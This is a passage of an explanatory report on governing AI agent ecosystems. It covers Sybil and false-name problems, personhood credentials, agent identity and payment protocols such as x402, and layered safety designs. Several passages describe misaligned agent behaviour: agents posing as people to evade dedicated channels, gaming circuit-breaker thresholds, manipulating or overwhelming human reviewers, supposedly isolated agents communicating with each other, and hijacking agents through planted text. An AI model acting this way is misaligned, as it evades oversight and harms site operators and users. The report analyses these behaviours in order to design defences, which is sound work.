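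False names defeat even VCG payments, which otherwise remove any reason for bidders to lie about value. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example with two items. Bidder 1 values each item at 7 and both at 14. Bidder 2 wants only the pair, at 12. Under one name, bidder 1 wins both items and pays 12, the value that bidder 2 loses. If bidder 1 instead uses two names, each bidding 7 for a different item, each name pays 12 − 7 = 5, for a total of 10, because the auction counts the other name's 7 as another bidder's gain.

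No cleverer payment rule can fix this. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction of this kind can always give the items to those who value them most and also leave bidders no reason to lie or use false names. Their argument can be followed with the same numbers:

1. Suppose such an auction exists, and two separate bidders want one item each, at 7, against the rival who wants the pair at 12. Each can be charged at most about 5, because a bid just above 5 would still have won.
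2. A single bidder who wants both items can then be charged at most about 10, or that bidder would split into two names.
3. Now take a bidder who values each item at 5.5 and the pair at 11. The rival should win, but this bidder can claim to value the items at 7 each, win both and pay about 10.

VCG remains safe when the items are identical and each additional one is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. An auction of interchangeable server time slots could meet these conditions, but one where agents need a flight and a hotel room together would not.

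### Which agent, who is accountable, and how many people

A site's operator may want to know which agent the site is dealing with, who is accountable for that agent, or whether a unique person is behind it. A system designed to answer one of these questions may be useless for another.

An agent ID identifies one running agent and can carry verified facts about it. Two copies of the same product need different IDs because they have different users, memories and tools. Chan and colleagues suggest that IDs could link sub-agents to the agent that created them, which would help investigators when an agent splits a harmful task into several parts. A site could also block one misbehaving agent without blocking everyone who uses the same product. But a user can start sixty agents with sixty genuine IDs, so IDs alone don't enforce a limit per user. Attackers could also steal IDs, or use leaked activity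 logs to find valuable targets.

Certification adds claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use, how much human oversight it has, or whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. These claims are only as reliable as the checks behind them. Chan and colleagues note that TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often made no checks at all. They also cite evidence that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified sites. Some claims may be impossible to check, such as a claim that an agent will never break a safety rule.

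Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a legally accountable person or organisation. Someone confirms who that is and then attaches the identity to the agent. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the names of agents' users and release them only for legal action, similar to how car licence plates work. A scam victim would then have someone to sue. Binding also makes duplicate accounts easier to trace, but it doesn't necessarily limit them, since one person can register several companies. Binding can also discourage whistleblowers and others with good reasons to stay anonymous.

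### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real, unique person, without saying which one. Adler and colleagues describe how it could work:

1. **Enrolment.** An issuer, such as a government or a non-profit organisation, checks that the applicant is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials. It can use a passport or tax number, a body measurement such as an iris scan, or the word of people already enrolled. The evidence usually depends on something that happened offline, so that an AI system cannot apply by itself.
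2. **Issue.** The person's phone creates a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key. The issuer lets the person add one public key to its list of valid keys. It can record that a passport number has had its turn without recording which key went with it.
3. **Proof.** When a site asks, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the site of a statement without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the user holds the private key for one of the public keys on the list.
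4. **Pseudonym.** The phone also computes a nullifier, a number derived from the credential and the site's identity by a formula that the site cannot reverse. A credential always gives the same nullifier at one site and a different one at every other site, so two sites cannot use it to match their records.
5. **Limit.** The site counts uses per nullifier. A limit of one check an hour then holds however many accounts or agents the person has, and a banned user who comes back produces the same nullifier.

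Credentials also expire, or the issuer checks from time to time that the original holder still has them.

Friedman and Resnick proposed "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers in 2001 and explained them with an envelope and carbon paper. The applicant writes a new name on a piece of paper and seals it in the envelope with the carbon paper. The issuer checks that this person has not applied before and signs the outside of the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the paper inside. The applicant now has a signed name that the issuer has never seen.

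Enrolment can also work without documents or body scans. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", social events where each real person gets one online persona. If all the parties take place at the same time, they meet Douceur's requirement that identities be checked simultaneously, because nobody can attend two at once.

However, the limit applies per issuer. A site that accepts credentials from five issuers may admit the same person five times, which brings the chance in the lottery back to 97%. Adler and colleagues accept a small number of credentials per person so that people can choose an issuer they trust. A site that needs a strict limit could accept only one issuer, but it would lose users who cannot or will not enrol with that issuer.

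### Delegating a credential to an agent

World, a crypto project that verifies people with an iris-scanning device called the Orb, extended its credential to agents in March 2026 with a toolkit called AgentKit. PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers* reports that World said it did this because sites block useful agents along with harmful bots, for instance when an assistant tries to book a restaurant table.

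The user first passes the Orb check, then registers the agent's wallet in AgentBook. The wallet holds the key the agent signs with. AgentBook is a program on World's blockchain that links wallets to verified people, according to the documentation of Browserbase, which provides web browsers for agents.

Exa's *What is AgentKit?* describes how such an agent can use Exa's search service without an account. When the agent visits, Exa replies that payment is required and includes a challenge for the agent to sign. Exa then checks the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook and gets an anonymous number for the person behind it. If that person has free searches left, the agent gets its results; otherwise it pays in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. AlexaBlockchain reports from World's developer documents that sites can count uses per person, so that several agents with the same user share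 one allowance.

AgentKit therefore lets Exa distinguish one person's agents from another's, but not learn which software an agent runs or whom to sue if something goes wrong. It may also protect privacy less well than the design Adler and colleagues describe. Exa describes a lookup that returns a number for the person, and does not mention a separate pseudonym for each site. If every site gets the same number, sites could combine their records of what one person's agents do.

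### Objections and replies

**Privacy** is the objection the cryptography answers best. In a well-designed system, sites cannot link a person's credential uses even if they collude with the issuer. But sites can still track people through their browsers, and timing can help identify them. In the system *Clear Human Web* (2026) describes, users' devices periodically get new proofs from the issuer, which sees who asked and when. If someone gets new proofs just before visiting a site, the issuer and the site can compare times and narrow down who visited.

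The issuer's name can also reveal a user's country. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) describes a remedy in which the user proves only that the issuer is in a set the site accepts. Checking whether a credential is still valid creates another trail. *ShadowPath* (2026) offers a way to make those checks private, but it does not protect against collusion between the issuer and the site.

All of this depends on the cryptography being secure. Adler and colleagues assumed that AI systems could not break it because it relies on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that had no known efficient solution in 2024, by people or AI systems. No one has proved that an efficient method is impossible, so issuers should probably design credentials whose algorithms they can replace.

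Identity systems can also exclude people, which is a harder problem to solve. Adler and colleagues cite figures showing that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. *ShadowPath* notes that people with old phones or poor connections may also struggle. Adler and colleagues recommend offering several ways to enrol, and would prefer sites to require a credential only for extra features.

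This reply is only partly convincing. If anyone can use the basic service without a credential, it is open to Sybil attacks, so the site has to ration it some other way. The credential also may not stay optional in practice. Adler and colleagues themselves expect that once trustworthy users can verify their agents, others will become suspicious of unverified agents.

**The power of issuers** worries people because a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create fake people for its own use. Adler and colleagues recommend audits, open-source software and a choice of issuers. Their paper endorses no particular system, but their affiliations deserve some scrutiny. Adler and Hitzig worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company that first developed World's credential. In the interviews for *Personhood Credentials* (2025),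 some users wanted a single issuer, such as the government, and others wanted several that could watch each other.

A working credential also gives sites more power. Someone banned by mistake can no longer start again under a new name, so a fair appeals process becomes much more important.

**Renting and coercion** threaten the limit. *Clear Human Web* says that in practice the limit depends on what an identity costs and who will sell one, and calls the record of earlier systems a warning. Adler and colleagues reply that a limit per credential keeps the damage small, because someone who wants 1,000 accounts at a site has to find 1,000 people. Expiry dates and repeated checks of the holder make long rentals harder, but they help less against coercion, since an abusive employer or relative can make the holder pass the check again.

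By the earlier calculation, a user who values a table at $10 would gain from renting a second identity in the lottery for less than $2.50, while a reseller who can sell a table for $100 might pay up to $50. Someone who never eats out loses nothing by lending their place in the draw, and because each site gets its own pseudonym, a ban from the restaurant site would not affect them on other sites. Credentials should therefore work well against people who want thousands of accounts for a tiny profit on each, but much less well where a single place is valuable.

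Delegation to agents makes it easier to rent out an identity. A user takes the same steps to register an agent's wallet as to register a paying stranger's wallet, and a site that receives only a valid signature cannot tell the two apart. The site could ask the user to confirm each valuable booking in person, but the user would then lose much of the convenience of an agent.

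## Published designs for governing whole agent ecosystems

Some researchers have designed whole systems for agents, in which identities, markets and emergency measures support each other, because a single measure may not work alone. For example, a congestion charge needs somebody to collect it, and a credential is useless at a site that does not accept it. The most detailed designs come from Chan and colleagues and from two papers by researchers at Google DeepMind. These are arguments about what should work, and none includes a test of its design.

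### Three functions of agent infrastructure

Chan and colleagues define agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how agents deal with others. They want it to attribute actions to whoever is responsible, shape agents' interactions, and detect and undo harm.

**Attribution** relies on agent IDs, certification and identity binding. Chan and colleagues cite a fraud in which one person generated music by computer, opened many fake accounts to stream it, and took millions of dollars from Spotify. If Spotify had linked every account to a legal identity, the fake accounts would all have led back to that person.

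**Shaping interactions** can mean separating agents' traffic from everyone else's. A booking site could give agents their own interface, or their own block of internet addresses, and attract them with looser rate limits than those on the pages for people. If malicious text began to spread between agents, the site could close the agent channel while people kept booking.

It is difficult to keep agents in their own channel. Suppose a site has 20 tables for 1,000 agents and 200 people, and reserves 10 tables for each group. An agent has a 1% chance of a table in its own channel but about a 5% chance if it poses as a person. Agents gain by switching until 400 have done so. Everyone then has a 1.7% chance, and the reserved tables no longer help people. Chan and colleagues hoped that agents would choose dedicated channels because agents struggled with pages designed for people, but warned in 2025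 that agents might soon get better at using those pages. The booking agent Instinct has evidently overcome much of that difficulty.

Agents could also bind themselves with a commitment device, a mechanism that enforces a promise. In the earlier example with two agents, suppose each puts down a deposit and forfeits it if it checks constantly. Any deposit above 3 makes hourly checking the better choice for both, just as a charge above 3 did. But enforcing this requires knowing how often each agent checked, and only the site knows that. An agent that never signed up can also check constantly and take the table. Chan and colleagues add that agents may cooperate at the expense of those outside their group, which on a booking site could mean people who book by hand.

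**Detecting and undoing harm** involves incident reports, which agents themselves could file, and rollbacks, which cancel an agent's actions. For example, two users could let their agents trade on the condition that the payment is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent tricked the other into ignoring its safeguards.

Easy rollbacks create moral hazard, because developers and users take less care when somebody else pays for their mistakes. For example, if an agent's restaurant booking is cancelled an hour before dinner, the restaurant may not be able to fill the table. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance premiums or deductibles, which would shift part of the cost back to the user.

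Rollbacks, unlike agent IDs, are useful even if few companies adopt them. Wide adoption also makes a standard's flaws hard to remove. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell each other where to send internet traffic, but the protocol doesn't check whether their claims are true. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider that was trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide. Even so, networks have been slow to adopt a version that lets them verify the claims.

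*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a platform for agents called Agentverse. It objects that Chan and colleagues do not address which services such a platform would have to provide. The objection is fair, although Chan and colleagues offer their proposals only as an incomplete catalogue of research directions.

### Sandbox economies

A sandbox economy is a set of linked markets for AI agents, partly separated from the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues' *Virtual Agent Economies* classifies these economies by whether anyone designed them and by how easily money and problems can cross their boundaries. The paper also proposed the equal-budget auctions described earlier.

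| | Permeable | Sealed |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergent** | Agents simply buy and sell in the ordinary economy | Some separation arises by itself, for instance because people and agents find it hard to trade |
| **Intentional** | Designers build a market with controlled links to the outside | Designers build a closed market for experiments |

Tomašev and colleagues expect a large, permeable economy to emerge by accident unless somebody intervenes. They also argue that permeability is a collective action problem, because it results from many people's choices and no single actor controls it.

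Suppose ten companies run markets for agents, and each could restrict payments between its market and the outside economy. A restriction would help protect the whole economy from a crash that starts among agents. But the company that imposed it would lose customers to the other nine, and a crash could still spread through their markets. Each company therefore does better by staying open, for the same reason that each booking agent does better by checking constantly.

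**Separate agent currencies** could provide part of the boundary. Suppose users have bought $10 million of agent credits and can convert only $100,000 a day, in total, back into dollars. If confidence in the credits collapses, at most $100,000 can leave on the first day, which gives regulators time to respond. The limit slows the damage, but users may still lose what they paid for the credits. It also inconveniences users who want their money back in normal times.

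Tomašev and colleagues expect **high-frequency negotiation** if most people have assistants that bargain for them. In their example, two agents try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way in return for agent currency, which it can spend later on something that matters more to its user. Users would want their agents to bargain more and more often to get the best deals, much as automated share-trading systems compete to react within fractions of a second.

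Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the extra computing could be seen as effort spent on reaching agreement. That seems too generous, because part of any negotiation divides a fixed gain. Suppose an extra round of bargaining wins a user $2 at the other user's expense and costs 50 cents in computing. As with constant checking, both agents will pay for the extra round and both users will end up worse off, in this case by 50 cents each. Tomašev and colleagues also cite early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals, and they warn that rapid trading between agents could cause sudden crashes.

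**Mission economies** would direct agent markets towards a public goal. Agents could earn a special currency for useful work, and when one agent relied on others, the credit would pass down the chain to each contributor. However, somebody has to choose the goal and measure progress, and agents may find ways to collect the reward without advancing the goal. Tomašev and colleagues admit that mission-oriented policies have yet to succeed in many of the areas proposed for them. They recommend small supervised trials, such as managing a university campus's energy grid or allocating water in a farming district. The energy grid seems a good first trial, because meters would show whether the agents had saved any energy.

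### Four layers of defence

The second Google DeepMind paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), considers a larger danger, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a network of less capable agents. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could find company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse the trends and a fourth coordinate the others. Tests of each agent alone could miss what the network can do. Most of the safeguards the paper proposes would also suit an ordinary market of shopping agents.

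The design has four layers:

- **Market design** covers the rules, prices and limits under which agents deal with each other.
- **Baseline agent safety** consists of entry requirements, such as resisting manipulation and stopping when an authorised person gives the order.
- **Monitoring and oversight** combines automated systems that watch for unusual patterns with trained people who can intervene.
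- **Regulatory mechanisms** include legal liability, insurance, common standards and limits on how much power one group of agents can acquire.

Each layer should catch some of what the others miss. If each missed one attack in ten and their failures were independent, only one attack in 10,000 would get past all four. If they all missed the same attacks, one in ten would get through. Tomašev and colleagues say the defence is robust if failures are largely uncorrelated. This condition is hard to meet because the agents and the AI systems overseeing them may run on the same few models.

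The market design layer begins with **insulation**. Agents would work in a market separated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. They would get outside information through vetted gateways, and a person would approve payments, messages and code before they took effect outside the market. Every agent would also need a verified legal owner to enter.

Inside the market, agents would pay for the harm they cause others. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a shared database that agents search. An agent that fills it with repetitive text makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate, so it would pay a fee based on how closely each new entry resembles existing ones. But similarity is an imperfect measure of harm. A second independent report that a restaurant has closed looks almost identical to the first, yet it makes the closure more certain. Tomašev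 and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that the fee would need a measure of value suited to each problem.

They also suggest a tiny tax on each interaction between agents, to discourage constant requests and brute-force haggling. This may not be enough. In the bargaining example above, an agent gains $1.50 by bargaining for one more round, so the tax would have to exceed $1.50 a round.

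**Deposits** would back up the charges. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would post a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. The less often the overseer catches cheating, the larger the bond must be. If cheating brings in $100 that the agent keeps even when caught, and the overseer catches one cheat in four, the bond must be more than $400 to deter cheating. Small developers might struggle to find that much for every task.

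**Circuit breakers** would slow or halt activity automatically when a measure of risk passed a set level. The warning signs could include a sudden rise in transactions, or one group of agents taking over a resource. The response would come in stages:

1. The market raises transaction costs or imposes rate limits on the agents or the part of the market where the trouble started.
2. If that is not enough, the market can pause all non-essential agent activity.
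3. The pause sends the case for analysis, and full activity resumes only after the analysts have identified the problem and contained it if necessary.

A local price increase is a sensible first step because agents with urgent business can carry on. It could fail if the agents are copies that all respond alike, in which case a rate limit is safer.

Agents might also learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, for example by spreading a burst of transactions over a longer period. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want some triggers to be secret and to change over time. Secrecy would make it harder for agents to rush their trades through before a halt. However, honest users would not know how much activity is safe, and could not easily tell whether the operator had applied the rule fairly.

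### What insulation costs

A market for agents is valuable because it can affect the real world, for example by booking a table through a restaurant's website, but every such link can also let harm escape. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. They prefer a partly open sandbox that monitors each link, and they propose starting with narrow uses that are easy to control.

Human approval would be one of the main checks on those links, but it does not scale well. If agents make a million transactions a day, 1% of them need approval, and each approval takes two minutes, the reviews would occupy 42 people full time. Requiring approval for every transaction would take about 4,200 people. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a capable system might also deliberately overwhelm its reviewers or manipulate them. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes that automated systems freeze suspicious transactions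 first and send only the most difficult cases to people. This reduces the workload but makes safety depend on those systems.

Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that in 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated turned out to have communicated with each other during a company's internal test. Isolation should be easier in such a test than in a market open to millions of users.

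These designs are far from finished. *Distributional AGI Safety* describes many of its measures as not yet fully developed in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) classes risk management for multi-agent systems as continuing research, while some other safety practices for agents are better established.

### Who should build it?

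In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Alan Chan argues that private companies have strong incentives to build most of the infrastructure agents need. Chan is the lead author of the infrastructure catalogue and works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, but wrote this paper in a personal capacity.

The argument starts with customer demand. Users prefer agents they can control, so developers gain by offering spending limits and undo functions. Agents are also more useful if they work smoothly with websites, and website owners want to admit customers while keeping out spam. Google and others are already building the necessary protocols.

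Chan concedes that these incentives are weaker for systemic risks. For example, if several businesses use the same company's agent to manage their stock, an attacker could hijack all of their agents with one piece of text on a supplier's website. Few users choose an agent for its effect on such risks. Chan therefore sees a stronger case for government involvement, but for now recommends little beyond monitoring. Governments are clearly needed only for access to the systems that verify official identity documents.

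The weakness Chan identifies applies to everyday harms as well as rare disasters, because a developer has little reason to prevent any harm that falls on outsiders, such as a slower booking site. The outsiders may still pay for protection themselves. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports on Cloudflare, which sells security services to websites. Cloudflare benefits if websites worry about agents, but its business also supports Chan's point that companies will build defences when somebody will buy them.

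Making victims buy their own protection is still wasteful. Suppose an agent's extra requests are worth $1 to its user and cost a website $3, and the site can block them for $2. Blocking is worthwhile for the site, but it still spends $2 because of somebody else's agent. Charging the user $3 would stop the requests without that expense, if the charge were cheap to collect.

Many users may reach a site through the same agent and look identical, so a site that blocks one bad user blocks them all, according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind World's iris-scanning credential, have proposed a way for sites to tell those users apart.

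People who book restaurant tables by hand are in a weaker position than websites, because each loses only a little when agents take the tables and none would pay for a new protocol. A booking site will protect them only as far as losing them would hurt its business. Private provision is therefore likely to work well for controls that users want, reasonably well for protecting large websites from damage, and poorly for preventing small losses spread over many people.

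Biometric Update cites a US poll by the fraud prevention company SEON in which 65% of respondents would hold the company behind an agent responsible for fraud. If courts or lawmakers made such companies liable, developers would have a direct reason to prevent fraud. A rule about fraud would not cover congestion, though, where no single agent does much harm.

Private provision could also leave a few companies in control. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) warn that companies which already dominate search, shopping or communication could make agents that favour their own products. An agent that has learned about its user for years would be hard to replace. They propose agents that users control, perhaps on their own computers, supported by open standards and competition rules. Lazar also co-wrote the infrastructure catalogue, so this worry is compatible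 with wanting the infrastructure.

Agents might instead weaken the platforms that now act as gatekeepers. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues that agents can connect services that were not designed to work together, which makes it easier to use several competing platforms. But it acknowledges that users could become locked in to their agents. *Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (2025) argues that moving control from platforms to agent providers does not necessarily help users, since neither can be relied on to represent them.

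Cloudflare already hosts AI agents and blocks unwanted bots. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, reports that Cloudflare has announced wallets and optional identities for agents. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*, it is also developing a protocol for proving that a person is behind a request, with support from Shopify and the makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox. The protocol is meant to be open, which should make it easier for competitors to offer the same service. Even so, one company could end up hosting an agent, vouching for it, handling its payments and running the system that decides whether it gets into a site.

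The Google DeepMind designs do not remove this danger, because a market with a central registry and an emergency stop gives great power to whoever runs them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people or AI systems that captured these controls could disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. Chan notes that a provider could also give favoured agents higher rate limits or secretly exempt them from its defences, and suggests that consumer protection agencies test for this. An agency could send identical requests using agents from different developers and compare how many get through.

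## How current protocols let agents identify themselves, talk and pay

Agents already use protocols that cover parts of these designs. A hypothetical purchase shows what each one does. A user asks her agent to book a table for two on Friday evening and pay a booking fee of up to $10. The agent has to find a booking service, arrange the details, show whom it works for and pay. A real purchase might use only one or two of these protocols, or none.

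### Finding the service and arranging the details

The AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024. It connects agents to tools, which are functions that other software offers, such as a search for free restaurant tables. The agent's software first requests a list of tools from the booking service. The service returns each tool's name, a description and the inputs it needs, such as a date and a party size. The agent then calls a tool with those inputs, and the service returns a result or an error message that helps the agent correct its request.

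Requests can also include the name and version of the software that sent them. The example name in Model Context Protocol (2026) is "my-app". The protocol recommends including this information but does not require it, and because the text is unsigned, a service cannot tell whether it is true. To learn more about an agent, a service can require it to sign in, and can then offer it only the tools its user may use. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) warns agents' software not to trust what a server claims about its tools' behaviour unless it trusts the server, and recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

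Suppose the user needs a table with room for a wheelchair, and the restaurant has its own agent that can answer questions about seating. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets the two agents exchange messages. The restaurant publishes an agent card, which specification.website's *A2A agent cards* describes as a file at a standard address on a website that lists the agent's name, its skills and where to send it messages. The user's agent sends its question, and the restaurant's agent can open a task that the user's agent can check later or cancel. Neither agent has to reveal its reasoning or tools to the other.

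If the restaurant signs its card, any later change to the text makes the signature invalid. But signatures are optional, and *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that a recipient also needs a policy on which signers to trust. A swindler can create a key and correctly sign a card for a restaurant that does not exist.

### Showing who sent the request

Web Bot Auth lets a website check which company operates an agent. It is a proposal under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The company publishes a public key on its own site. For each request, the agent uses the matching private key to sign the address of the site it is visiting and the signature's start and expiry times. The visited site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. A copied signature would not work at another site, and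 would work at the same site only until it expired.

A valid signature shows only that the request came from somebody who holds the company's private key. Because it does not identify the user or show that the agent will behave well, a site may still have to block all of a company's agents to stop one.

IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a draft for authorising agents, uses the same signing standard, HTTP Message Signatures. The agent signs every request with a key tied to a token, which is a piece of data that describes the agent. Anyone who copies the token cannot use it without the key.

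IETF's *AAuth-Headers* (2026) lets a site require a signature from any key, a verified agent identity, an action by the user, or an approval that may take time to arrive. A signature from any key lets the site recognise a returning agent without learning its name. This helps the site remember a customer's preferences, but it doesn't prevent a Sybil attack, because an agent can create a new key for every request.

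### Proving what the user authorised

The booking service may also want to check that the user asked for this table. An agent such as Instinct, which logs in with its user's password, can do anything the user can do on the site. **Delegated authorisation** is safer. The user signs in to the service herself and approves a token that lets the agent make bookings, for example, but not change her address. The agent sends the token with its requests, and the service checks that it is valid and covers the action. If the agent misbehaves, the service can cancel the token and leave the user's account open. This would have helped the investor who could not book dinner with his parents.

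**x401** is a draft protocol for proving facts about the person behind an agent, such as age, country of residence or being a real person. Buchner and Louie, in *x401*, describe an exchange that would work like this for the table:

1. The booking service tells the agent which proof it requires. It includes a challenge, a fresh random value that stops anyone from reusing an old proof.
2. The agent passes the challenge and its own identifier to the user's wallet, an app that holds her credentials. With her authorisation, the wallet returns a proof.
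3. The agent repeats its request with the proof attached. The service checks that it trusts the issuer of the credential, that the credential has not expired, and that the proof matches both the challenge and the agent.
4. The service can then give the agent a short-lived token, so that it need not prove the same thing at every request.

Buchner and Louie work for Proof, a company that sells digital identities. According to Proof, the agent presents a mandate of limited scope that the user has authorised. Each service has to decide which agent identifiers it accepts, because the draft does not prescribe one way to identify agents.

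**The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)**, from Google, handles the purchase itself. It records the user's instructions and approvals, according to Help Net Security's *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization*. The user can sign a mandate for an exact purchase, or sign conditions in advance, such as a table for two on Friday with a fee of no more than $10. The seller and the payment company can check the purchase against the mandate, which also serves as evidence if the user later disputes the charge. The mandate protects the user only as far as its conditions go. If the user wanted a quiet restaurant but didn't include that in the conditions, the agent could book a noisy bar without violating the mandate.

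### Paying with x402

The web has had a reply code meaning "payment required", number 402, for decades, but it had no agreed use. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched a protocol called x402 in May 2025 that uses this code to let software pay for each request. The buyer needs a crypto wallet but no account with the seller. If the booking fee is $5, the exchange goes as follows, according to the x402 specification and the security analysis by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*:

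1. **Request.** The agent asks the booking service for the table.
2. **Payment required.** The service replies with code 402 and its terms, which include the price, the digital currency, the blockchain, the wallet to pay and a time limit. The currency is nearly always USDC, which is pegged to the dollar.
3. **Signed authorisation.** The agent repeats the request and attaches a signed permission to move $5 from the user's wallet to the service's. The signature covers both wallets, the amount, the period in which the permission is valid and a random number that works only once. In the specification's example, the permission lasts 65 seconds.
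4. **Verification.** The service forwards the permission to a facilitator, a company that handles the blockchain for sellers. The facilitator checks the signature, the wallet's balance, the amount, the dates and the match with the seller's terms, then simulates the transfer to see whether it would succeed.
5. **Work.** The service prepares what it is selling, in this case by reserving the table.
6. **Settlement.** The service asks the facilitator to carry out the payment. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain, pays the network's fee and reports the result.
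7. **Delivery.** The service sends the agent the booking confirmation and details of the payment.

The facilitator does not hold the money at any point, according to Cloudflare.

### The gap between paying and receiving

When a shop checks a payment card, the bank sets the money aside until the shop collects it. In x402, verification only shows that the money was in the wallet at that moment. Suppose a wallet contains $5 and its owner sends ten $5 requests to ten sellers at once. All ten checks can succeed even though the wallet can cover only one payment, so a seller that delivers right after the check may get nothing. A seller that waits for settlement avoids this risk, but the buyer then has to trust it to deliver, because x402 payments are effectively irreversible and there is no bank to dispute them with.

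*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports that both kinds of failure occur in practice, based on over 25,000 payment requests run mostly on test systems. When sellers delivered before settlement, up to 5.18% of requests received a result although the payment later failed, even with an honest facilitator. In other tests, the buyer paid and received nothing. The paper also proves that, if the facilitator is honest, waiting until the blockchain has firmly recorded a payment makes unpaid delivery very unlikely. The wait slows each purchase, which matters for an agent that makes hundreds of small ones.

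Facilitators are a weak point because many sellers share them. Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators, which together handled 99% of x402 transactions, against eight security rules. They found 49 violations, and every facilitator broke at least one rule. Some flaws let buyers avoid paying, while others let attackers run up the facilitator's network fees or steal its assets. The facilitators later acknowledged the problems and adopted mitigations.

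Another flaw is that the buyer's signature covers the seller and the amount but not the item. In *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) used payment authorised for one item to get another at the same price, and succeeded in all 100 trials. They also found that 38% of the hosts in a large x402 directory offered several items at one price. The seller still gets its money, but buyers may be able to get around its rules. For example, if tables on Tuesday and Friday both cost $5 and the service limits who can book on Fridays, a buyer might use a payment for Tuesday to book a Friday table. Ling and colleagues propose that the buyer sign the complete request, so that the payment is valid for nothing else.

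*A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a repair that ties payment to the work itself. The buyer first deposits money on the blockchain, and an intermediary sets aside the price of each request. The seller carries out the request on trusted hardware, a part of a computer that its owner cannot tamper with and that can prove which program it ran. The hardware encrypts the result with a secret number and sends it to the intermediary with an incomplete payment signature. The seller can complete the signature and collect the money only by revealing the secret, which also unlocks the result. If the intermediary stops responding, the seller can claim its money on the blockchain, but doing so also reveals the secret.

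Because most of this happens off the blockchain, the prototype handled up to 2,875 requests a second with a delay of about 0.35 seconds. However, the guarantee depends on the hardware, and attacks that extract secrets from it indirectly are outside the design's scope. The repair also suits digital goods better than services such as restaurant meals, because it can prove that a booking program ran and returned a confirmation, but not that the restaurant will keep the table.

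### Do the protocols prevent overload?

A price per call can limit use, as the theory of congestion charges predicts, but a small fixed price limits steady checking more than it limits rushes, when each request delays others most. Suppose the booking service charges 1 cent each time an agent checks for a table. An agent that sends 200 requests an hour for a week pays $336, so its user will probably tell it to check less often. When new tables are released, an agent that checks every 0.4 seconds for one minute pays only $1.50, and anyone who badly wants the table will pay that.

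A seller can do better with x402, because each reply includes a newly set price. The seller could charge a cent at midnight and a dollar when tables are released, and the x402 Foundation documents dynamic pricing in its software. But the specification has no field for load and no rule tying the price to it. The extensions listed in the x402 documentation, such as signed receipts and safe retries, add neither. Each seller therefore has to design its own congestion charge.

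Few sellers seem to vary their prices from one request to the next. Ling and colleagues identified up to 2,835 listed services whose computing costs vary by request, and almost all of them charged a fixed price, with a median of 1 cent. Some sellers instead have the buyer authorise a maximum, then charge what the request actually cost. This price reflects the seller's own costs, but not the delay the request causes other users.

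AI services are difficult to price because a model may do a lot of hidden reasoning before giving a short answer. Ling and colleagues prove a limit on prices that depend only on the visible answer. Suppose two requests produce the same answer, but one costs the seller 1 cent and the other 9. If the price is 1 cent, the seller receives a ninth of what the second request costs, and if it is 9 cents, the first buyer pays nine times the cost. The best compromise is 3 cents, which is wrong by a factor of three for both requests. In general, if the highest cost is *k* times the lowest, no such price can keep both errors below a factor of √*k*. The seller could also bill for the hidden reasoning, but then the buyer needs some way to check the bill.

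x402 also leaves the first request free. An agent that is waiting for a lower price has to keep asking for quotes, and the service has to answer each one. A service that requires both x401 and x402 may receive three requests for one booking: the original, one with proof and one with proof and payment. Reusable tokens reduce this on later visits. Refusing a request is usually much cheaper than fulfilling it, but a site still needs ordinary rate limits to protect itself from a flood of unpaid requests.

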